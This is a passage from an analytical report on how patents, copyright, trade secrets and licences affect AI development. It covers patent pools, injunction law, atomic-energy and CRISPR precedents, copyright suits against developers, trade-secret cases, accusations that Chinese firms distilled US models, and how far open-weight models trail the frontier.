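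Members can still sue each other, and SAIL will not pay for anyone's defence. It also does not protect members from patents held by non-members. Anthropic had been a member for three months when the Tennessee foundation sued it.

Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI did not join SAIL, and none of them answered Scherer's request for comment. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested to Scherer that several top firms want to keep their tools proprietary while business is good. That may explain Google or Nvidia, which have large portfolios, but it explains xAI less well, since xAI has almost no patents and would give up almost nothing by joining. In April, SAIL had not ruled out Chinese members, though its manager worried about companies with a history of ignoring intellectual property. Yehua Zhang, a lawyer in China, responded by proposing that China build its own pool. If two such pools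 formed, patents could come to divide one group of developers from the other, even though they seldom divide developers within a group.

### Whether patents will matter more once methods settle

Patents may matter little now because the technology is changing so fast. A developer can replace a method before its patent is granted, and a leader gains more from building its next model than from suing over the last one. Both the pace of change and leaders' incentives could shift. Crouch expects leaders to start caring about patents when competitors begin to catch up. The number of patent families on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to more than 14,100 in 2025, according to WIPO, and any resulting patents will last into the 2040s. WIPO expects understanding them to become more important. *Desjardins* should also make it easier to get patents on training methods from the US patent office.

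Older patents could gain value too. Ritti (2026), in *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents*, notes that researchers had widely cited the two Tennessee patents, but nobody had tried to enforce them. She thinks the case may lead other universities to re-examine their own patents. Universities face little risk of a countersuit because they don't sell chatbots.

Hardware patents may be a more immediate risk, because a patent owner can buy a chip and take it apart to check for infringement. The law firm Katten describes suits by Xockets, which holds patents on processors that move data around data centres. One suit asked for an order to halt sales. In June 2025 Xockets filed two complaints against Amazon, one over three patents and the other over four. ParTec, a German supercomputer company, sued Microsoft over three patents in a case involving a supercomputer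 for OpenAI. ip fray's *U.S. judge denies Microsoft motion to postpone ParTec patent trial* reported that the judge refused to delay a trial set for June 2026. An order against a widely used chip or server design could slow several developers at once, even if it did not mention any AI model, although the hardware makers would probably pay a great deal to avoid it.

The British patent firm Marks & Clerk compares SAIL to the patent pools that formed around sewing machines, video compression and mobile phones. On this view, AI is leaving its land-grab phase and will develop something like standard-essential patents, which everyone has to use because they cover part of a common technical standard. A phone must follow the 4G standard to connect to a 4G network, but a language model can answer a question well whatever training method its developer used, so there is much less pressure to settle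 on one. Common standards are more likely where AI agents connect to other companies' software.

Regulation could also create patents that developers cannot avoid using. *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), by the law firm CMS, points to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which are writing standards for the EU's AI Act and have rules for patents that a standard requires. If the only practical way to meet a safety standard were to use one company's patented method, every developer selling in Europe would need a licence. In telecoms, however, owners of such patents usually promise to license them to everyone on fair and reasonable terms. An owner bound by a similar promise would earn steady royalties but have little freedom to refuse a licence.

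## Using intellectual property to set conditions on a technology

Some owners of intellectual property care more about how others develop a technology than about royalties. Suppose a university patents a training method and licenses it only to developers that let outsiders test their models before release. A developer can accept that condition, switch to another method, or use the patented method without permission and risk a lawsuit. The last choice is riskier if a court would order the developer to stop using the method than if it would only order the developer to pay.

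### Orders to stop and orders to pay

American patent owners who won in court used to get an injunction, an order to stop infringing, nearly every time, according to *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (Seaman, 2016). That changed in 2006, when the Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange*. Lower courts had found that eBay infringed a MercExchange patent, but the justices unanimously rejected the general rule that the winner gets an injunction. A patent owner now has to show that the infringement does it irreparable harm, that money would not make up for that harm, that an injunction would be fair given the hardship to each side, and that it would not hurt the public.

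Most patent holders who win in court still get an injunction. In a summary of Seaman's results on the blog Written Description (2015), the rate after the ruling is 72.5%, but only 16% for patent assertion entities, companies whose business is enforcing patents. The gap remains after allowing for the type of technology and the court. Judges mostly recognise harms that competitors suffer, such as lost market share, and a university that wants safer AI loses no market share when a developer ignores its terms. However, the Supreme Court did say that university researchers who prefer to license their patents might pass the test.

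Software patent owners win injunctions less often than most other patent owners. A 2017 study, reported in IPBiz's *The unintended consequences of eBay* (2017), found that courts granted injunctions in 50% of software cases and 84.2% of pharmaceutical ones. Even these rates may overstate an owner's chances, because owners with weak arguments may have stopped asking. Acri's *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, which covers cases filed from 2000 to 2023, found that the eBay ruling reduced requests for injunctions as well as grants.

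A patent owner has much less bargaining power if a court would award a royalty instead of ordering the infringer to stop. Suppose a developer would earn 100 with the patented method and 60 with the best alternative. If the court would order it to stop, the developer should accept any condition that costs it up to 40. If the court would let it continue for a royalty of 5, it should reject any condition that costs more than 5. In the second case, the owner loses most of its power to withhold, the third condition for leverage. It also loses the fifth, the ability to tie supply to conduct, because a developer that pays a court-ordered royalty has not promised to test anything.

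A patent owner cannot stop the US government from using its invention. Under a federal statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *28 U.S.C. § 1498*, the owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". Congress extended this rule to use by government contractors in 1918, according to a court's account republished in KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. So even if a patent owner bans military use in every licence it signs, a company without a licence could still use the invention in its work for the Pentagon, and the government would have to pay. The statute does not protect the same company's sales to ordinary customers.

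### Patents on atomic energy

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and applied for a British patent on it in June 1934. A 1907 law let him assign the patent to the Admiralty and keep it secret, and the Patent Office did not publish it until 1949.

The patent contained less than its reputation suggests. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that it described "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Wellerstein explains that Szilard instead imagined uncharged particles passing between elements such as carbon and beryllium, with each reaction releasing the particle that would set off the next. Szilard did not know of any element that would keep this going.

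Accounts differ on why Szilard assigned his patent to the Admiralty. Physics World presents the assignment as an attempt to keep the idea of an atomic bomb from spreading. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and wanted British officials to take the idea seriously. Grace later wrote a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the study found that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. A British patent could not have restrained Germany.

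Szilard had more success when, after the discovery of fission, he cabled other physicists and urged them not to publish on chain reactions. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published his measurement of how many neutrons fission releases. Grace concludes that this publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. She also thinks Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project, although it fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

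Szilard tried to use ownership again inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He and Enrico Fermi had invented the first reactor, and according to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard tried to use his rights to gain more say over how officials ran the project. General Leslie Groves, its head, told him to sign them over or leave, and he signed. A radio story from WVIA (2008) mentions only a fight over money, so his motives may have been mixed. Either way, his bargaining position was weak, because the government could use any patent and pay later, while Groves could take away his place on the project, which he couldn't get any other way.

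In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt directed that the Manhattan Project be controlled through patents as far as possible, according to the official history, Manhattan District (1946). Officials added a contract clause letting the government decide who would own each invention, and renegotiated older contracts to match. By the end of 1946 they had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications, which they filed in secret. Wellerstein reports that they wanted a legal basis for controlling atomic energy after the war, and wanted to prevent scientists and contractors from using patents to influence government policy.

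They achieved that second aim. *Restricted Data* recounts that French physicists who had worked on reactors applied for patents, and Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, had the applications declared secret. This put off any argument over ownership or payment. Even an essential patent could do little, as Fermi's case shows. He and his colleagues in Rome had patented a way to slow down neutrons that reactors depended on. The government used the method throughout the war and paid for it only in 1953. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) puts the price at $300,000, far less than the two sides had first agreed. Fermi's considerable influence on the bomb came from his skill as a physicist rather than the patent.

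Patents were a poor way to control the bomb itself. At a hearing, Senator Brien McMahon asked why the government needed patent applications on a bomb. The project's patent adviser, Captain Robert Lavender, replied that outsiders would soon file their own and that being first to file was a great advantage. Newman and Miller noted drily in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that anyone who privately built an atomic bomb would be infringing public property and could face a civil suit.

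Congress chose stronger tools in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act revoked patents on inventions useful only for making bomb material or atomic weapons, compensated their owners, and barred anyone from making such equipment without a government licence. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) concludes that, in hindsight, patents were "inadequate, if not unnecessary" as a means of control, but that they made more sense to officials facing a new weapon that almost no law yet covered.

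### Gene-editing licences that forbid uses

Private owners have since tried a more modest approach, licensing a technology widely but forbidding particular uses. CRISPR is a tool for disabling, replacing or inserting pieces of DNA, and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds some of the main patents on it. In 2014 the institute gave Editas Medicine an exclusive licence for human medicine, but Editas may not edit human embryos or germ cells (those that pass genes to children), or modify animal cells to grow organs for transplant into people.

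A 2016 licence to the seed company Monsanto bans three more uses: gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population; making sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year; and research aimed at selling tobacco products. Rozen, the Broad's business chief, explained in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* that licensees may still study tobacco plants for basic research or use them to manufacture other products.

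Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*, argue that such terms can restrain a technology while lawmakers decide what to do. A patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus. It often invented the technology, so it may foresee the dangers early. Courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines, and the restrictions end with the patent. They acknowledge that a licensee will expect a discount for accepting a restriction, and that the owner has to take responsibility for hard ethical judgements on behalf of everyone else. Other scholars object that the patent owner is unelected and can drop its restrictions as easily as it adopted them.

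Ebrahim (2025) wants to go further and build bioethical principles into patents and licences generally. According to a governance framework quoted in *The Role of Patents and Licensing*, patent holders have "a reasonable amount of influence" over how a technology develops. The Broad's bans are weaker evidence of this influence than they seem, because Monsanto might have kept to some of them anyway. For example, no company had ever sold sterile seeds, and a UN body had called for a moratorium on them in 2000. The tobacco clause may have cost Monsanto more, since selling tobacco products is legal and profitable.

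The bans also do little to stop the people most likely to break them. The Broad now has more than 200 non-exclusive licences and refuses to license human germline editing at all, but according to the Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems*, academic and nonprofit researchers need no written licence. Caribou, which also holds CRISPR patents, excludes germline editing and gene drives in its standard licence, so a company can't easily escape the bans by going to a different patent owner. But a scientist can still ignore the patents altogether. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, and a Chinese criminal court later sent him to prison.

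These licences work best on companies that need regulators' approval and want to sell openly, because the owner can see what they are doing. The biologist Kevin Esvelt tried to make academics' work visible in the same way. Guerrini and colleagues report that he planned to enforce his gene-drive patents against researchers who did not disclose their plans and the safety issues. That condition requires only information, so it places little burden on a careful researcher.

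### Use restrictions on downloadable models

Some AI developers attach similar bans to open-weight models. In 2022 the research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a licence that forbids several uses, including giving medical advice. Meta's licence for its Llama models bans military uses and weapons development. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out must also ask Meta for separate permission to use it.

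The user limit is easy to enforce because only a few well-known companies are that large, but the bans on particular uses are hard to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted a Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said this broke its rules, but the weights were already public. A few days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so it was now choosing which militaries to allow instead of banning them all.

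Licence terms also disappear as people pass models along. Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, to software on GitHub, where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the cases where software used a model, the software's makers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. This figure doesn't measure harmful uses, and many of those programmers may never have wanted to do anything the licence forbade. But anyone who takes the software from them may never see the restriction.

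Even an owner determined to enforce a model's licence might not be able to. Copyright protects human authorship, and a computer sets the model's weights during training, so a court might find no copyright in them. The licence would then be only a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to it. Users who dislike the terms can also choose another model, such as R1, which DeepSeek released in 2025 under a licence with almost no conditions.

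### Slowing AI with patent suits

On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from advanced AI, and on similar sites, some people have proposed using patents to slow AI development. The argument needs five premises:

1. People who want slower progress can get a valid patent on something frontier developers need.
2. They can prove that developers use it.
3. A court will order developers to stop, or the suit will cost them enough to slow them down.
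4. Developers cannot quickly work around the patent.
5. The delay makes AI safer overall.

The weaknesses of AI patents described earlier, such as doubtful eligibility and secret training methods, count against the first two. A campaigner could buy older patents, as companies that make their money from litigation do, or try to invent something before the developers do. But patents are public, so a campaigner who invented a method first would be teaching it to the developers.

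A court order to stop using the patented technology is also unlikely because campaigners, like patent assertion entities, would have no products to protect. If they offered licences in exchange for safety measures, developers would argue that the patent could be priced.

The best precedent for the proposal is a lawsuit over the BlackBerry phone. NTP, a company with patents and no products, sued the phone's maker and came close to getting a court to shut down its American service. During the case, the US government asked the court to protect service for its own officials. Despite the credible threat of a shutdown, the dispute ended in March 2006, two months before the eBay ruling, with BlackBerry's maker paying NTP $612.5 million and continuing the service.

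Even without an injunction, legal costs and royalties might slow a small company, but Anthropic and OpenAI could easily pay them. A campaign that ruined start-ups but had little effect on the largest developers would change who builds frontier AI more than how fast the leaders move. Patent cases are also slow, so developers would have years to design around the patent.

Winning a suit might not help either. An American court order would leave Chinese developers free to train at home, and a suit against one developer would help its rivals, including less careful ones. Someone who values even a few months' delay could reply that suing every American developer at once avoids part of this problem. Patenting a safety technique and charging for it would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to use it.

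A campaigner with a valid patent would do better to ask for a condition that costs the developer little, such as publishing test results. The developer would save money by agreeing if the condition cost less than the royalty it would otherwise pay. There is no well-known case of such a bargain over a frontier model.

### Copyright in training data

Authors, publishers and record companies have put far more pressure on AI developers than patent owners have. Their works are in the training data, and copyright gives them stronger remedies. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that a defendant wilfully copied, without proof of loss, and can order the destruction of infringing copies. Injunctions are less certain than they were because the eBay test also applies to copyright. An early study found that courts still granted copyright injunctions at a very high rate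 in the first four years after eBay. Sag and Samuelson, two law professors who later returned to the question, call this lag between cause and effect hysteresis.

The main defence in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without permission, depending largely on its purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over books in Claude's training data. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

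That left Anthropic facing a class-action trial by copyright owners over the piracy. The case covered roughly 500,000 works, so at the maximum of $150,000 per work, the award could have reached about $75 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to retrain or withdraw any model.

Copyright had already changed Anthropic's behaviour by then. The ruling describes how, before anyone sued, the company grew wary of pirated books for legal reasons and spent millions of dollars buying printed ones, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. Copyright did influence how the company got its data, but the model still learned from books, and the authors had no say in what it could do. If other courts follow Alsup, a developer can buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars and train on it without asking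 the author.

Other judges may not all follow Judge William Alsup, who ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic in June 2025 that training on books was fair use. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. He also rejected the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology, because they would find a way to pay. In November 2025 a Munich court went further, holding that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If a model is itself an infringing copy, the copyright owner can ask a court to have it withdrawn. In its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of models that contained its articles.

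So far the usual outcome has been payment. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, made a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, less than 0.05% of what OpenAI raised in February 2026. Such deals give developers fresh news and remove a legal risk, but a developer that could not agree on a price could train on other text, because no publisher holds enough of the world's writing for its refusal to be a serious obstacle. A class action brings hundreds of thousands of authors together, but it mainly settles what a developer owes for past copying.

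Music is different because three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, control most commercially successful recordings. In 2024 they sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose models generate songs. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Udio stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to build a new service on licensed music. A month later Warner settled with Suno, which agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. The labels were able to change the products because music generators need their recordings and have few substitutes for them. But neither Suno nor Udio builds frontier models, and a developer of general-purpose models could drop music altogether and lose little.

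A copyright suit can also put a developer out of business before a court rules. In 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for using Westlaw's summaries of court decisions to train a rival search tool. The cost of the case left Ross unable to raise money, and it closed in January 2021. Four years later a federal judge ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use.

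## Trade secrets and copying through a model's outputs

Frontier developers protect their work mostly by keeping it secret. The weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone with a copy needs only enough chips to run the finished model. Developers also hide the training recipe (the order of the training stages and their many settings) and the data mixture (how much of each kind of text they use and what they discard). Failed experiments are worth hiding too, because a rival who knows which nine of ten training methods failed can skip most of the search.

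### What trade secret law covers

In the United States, a company can sue over a stolen trade secret under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or similar state laws. It has to show that the secret is valuable, that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, such as limiting access and having staff sign confidentiality agreements, and that someone misappropriated it. Misappropriation means getting the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or persuading an employee to break a promise of secrecy, or using or disclosing it with reason to know it was obtained that way.

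A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay the owner for the owner's losses and the defendant's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, with a maximum of 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

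The Act allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, though neither is a defence to patent infringement. Secrecy is also hard to restore after a leak. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove the copies, but it couldn't make the weights secret again.

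Employees who leave a lab take what they know with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor. Its courts have also rejected the argument that an employee can be kept from a new job because they would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. Departing researchers may not copy files or reveal secrets, but they may use their general skill, and courts can find it hard to distinguish that skill from the secrets. English law allows reasonable non-competes. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some London researchers to paid non-competes of up to a year, which in AI is long enough for much of what they know to go out of date.

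Trade secrets are a poor tool for imposing conditions on others. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Confidentiality agreements solve part of this problem. But if a developer licensed its best training recipe to a rival that agreed, for example, to outside safety testing, the developer would give up its lead, and it couldn't take the recipe back if the rival stopped the tests.

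### Proving a theft

xAI found out how hard it is to prove that a competitor stole something when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, in a passage quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or that they used anything stolen once they worked there. Lin gave xAI a month or so to try again.

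The new complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend, because continuing would be "futile". xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets or that the presentation disclosed any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that, under the ruling, asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

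At this stage a judge decides only whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would add up to a plausible claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that nobody took anything. xAI lost before it could demand OpenAI's internal messages and code, where any evidence that OpenAI used xAI's secrets would be. A company's own computer logs may show what a departing engineer downloaded, but not what the new employer did with it. The owner of a patent on a training method has much the same problem.

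Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, got evidence for its trade secret case against Uber partly by luck. In 2017 a supplier accidentally copied Waymo in on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own. Waymo also found from its logs that an engineer who later led Uber's self-driving work had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. Uber settled during the trial in 2018, giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promising not to use Waymo's confidential information.

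In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents concerned AI chips, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) says he wanted them for a start-up in China. His lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that the prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law. The jury rejected that defence after three hours of deliberation.

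Ding's prosecutors had an easier task than xAI because they had to prove only what one person copied and why, not that a rival had built something with it. But Ding began copying the files in 2022, more than three years before the verdict. Although the threat of prison may deter other engineers, a conviction comes too late to protect the secrets already copied.

### Copying through a model's answers

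Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, so a competitor can do it without stealing anything from the developer's computers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate in itself. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's closed model without permission.

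Selling access to a model keeps its weights secret but gives every customer samples of what its training achieved. A good answer to a hard programming question reflects the developer's extensive work choosing examples and grading attempts, and the customer benefits from that work without seeing how it was done. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, a former Alibaba engineer says the attraction of training on such answers is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. A model trained this way still falls short of the original's full range, and its developer still needs advanced chips to train and run it.

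Whether distillation counts as theft is unsettled. Some legal specialists cited in Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* think it probably doesn't, because a model's output is unlikely to be intellectual property in the way a book is, and the distiller learns from the output instead of republishing it. American developers make a similar argument when authors sue them over training data. Distillation doesn't seem to be theft under trade secret law either, since a reply is no longer secret once the developer has sent it to a customer.

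The developers have a better argument that the distiller got the replies by improper means. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes that a company offered free on its website. A US appeals court held that this could be misappropriation of the database behind the quotes, even though each quote was public. Misrepresentation is also an improper means under the statute, so a developer's case would be stronger if the distiller had opened accounts under false names. No court is known to have applied this reasoning to a language model.

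Contracts are more direct. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also bars Chinese companies from using Claude. These terms let a developer close an account and sue the customer for breach of contract. They don't bind a company that never agreed to them, and a Chinese developer may get a model's answers through a foreign reseller. The lawyers in the Hindustan Times article expect that conclusive evidence will be hard to collect and see little benefit in a long court case when the industry moves so fast. Developers still base their complaints on terms of service because copyright law is too uncertain, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* explains.

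### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly distilling its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* puts that campaign at 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between April and June.

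Anthropic reported larger figures again in September. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic attributed over 23 million between May and July to Moonshot. This Alibaba count covers some of the same months as the earlier one, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

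Besides ordinary distillation, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly sent some of their own customers' questions to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and then trained on the exchanges. If so, Moonshot was selling some customers a competitor's product under its own name.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much they helped. If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, a figure assumed only to give a sense of scale, 200 million exchanges would total 200 billion tokens, just over 1% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3. But they could supply a large part of the much smaller data set used for post-training.

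People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, quoted in WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, calls distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks it may have helped them earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. His view deserves some weight, since his employer is one of the accusers. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

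Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation and credited original changes to the model's architecture. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation to US Commerce Department officials as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

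The American government has mostly made threats. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, would be "on the table". Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter against sweeping restrictions, which 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. OpenAI signed it, although it had accused DeepSeek. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any developer over distillation. It had put Z.ai on the list in January 2025 for other reasons. Zhou describes limits on what government agencies may buy, proposals in Congress and technical defences by developers.

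Those technical defences may already have slowed a competitor. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on a smaller existing model. This explanation for the delay rests on one anonymous source, and Z.ai did not comment. If it is right, Anthropic and OpenAI helped slow a rival without going to court, by cutting off its access to their models' outputs.

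### How long a lead lasts

The time lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly indicates how long secrecy protects a lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

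The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the result depends partly on the date of the measurement. The gap at release also varied among earlier flagship models, at 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a comparison made for the research group Epoch AI in October, found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might have narrowed the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months with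 slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, but about seven on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can deliberately prepare models for public questions, or the questions can end up in the training data, so public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. The gap may also be wider on private tests because they cover harder skills.

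All these figures compare published models. Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score with a private model well before they release one, which would make the real lead longer. The gap is also wider for people without a data centre. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the overall gap at about 4.4 months, but in its own figures, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score on another general index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's set-up for running Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips.

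Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of secrecy and compute on the gap. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and people familiar with the company say it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. American rules that took effect on 19 November restrict this kind of rental. An extra six months per release is twice the gap that Raschka measured, so compute clearly matters a lot. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects blocking distillation mainly to slow the post-training of interim releases, and limits on compute to hold back the large pretraining runs behind new flagships.

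But compute can't be the whole explanation. Amazon owns one of the world's largest clouds, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have spent less on Ergo than it could have, but it did not get the recipes just by having plenty of chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have a great deal of compute, and all three make models near the top even though they keep their methods from each other. Skilled teams with enough chips seem to rediscover most of what their rivals know, or learn it from people they hire.

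Secret recipes probably account for only part of the three-month lead on general tests, with compute accounting for the rest. That estimate assumes competitors can learn from the leaders' answers, so better protection against distillation would presumably lengthen the lead. Money may matter more over a longer period. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the long-run gap more to economics than to ability, since revenue pays for the next round of investment.

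The gap also limits how long a closed developer can control what people do with a new ability. Anthropic or OpenAI can refuse to help a customer attack computer systems, but refusing prevents much less once anyone can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

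## Investments and cloud partnerships

Developers share some of their secrets with outsiders, mainly the cloud providers that finance them. In a cloud partnership, a provider invests in a developer, rents it compute and usually sells its models to the provider's customers. The developer gets chips in quantities that few others could supply, and the provider gets a very large customer and a popular model to sell. Microsoft formed such a partnership with OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google each formed one with Anthropic in 2023.

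### What the partners agree to

Equity is part ownership of the developer. Ordinary shares carry votes, and shareholders with enough votes can replace the directors, so a large voting stake could give an investor influence over anything the developer does, including its safeguards. Non-voting shares mainly affect who profits. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares.

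A revenue share gives one partner a percentage of the other's sales. It affects who profits, and when the developer pays the share, it also gives the partner a reason to want the developer to sell more, and sooner.

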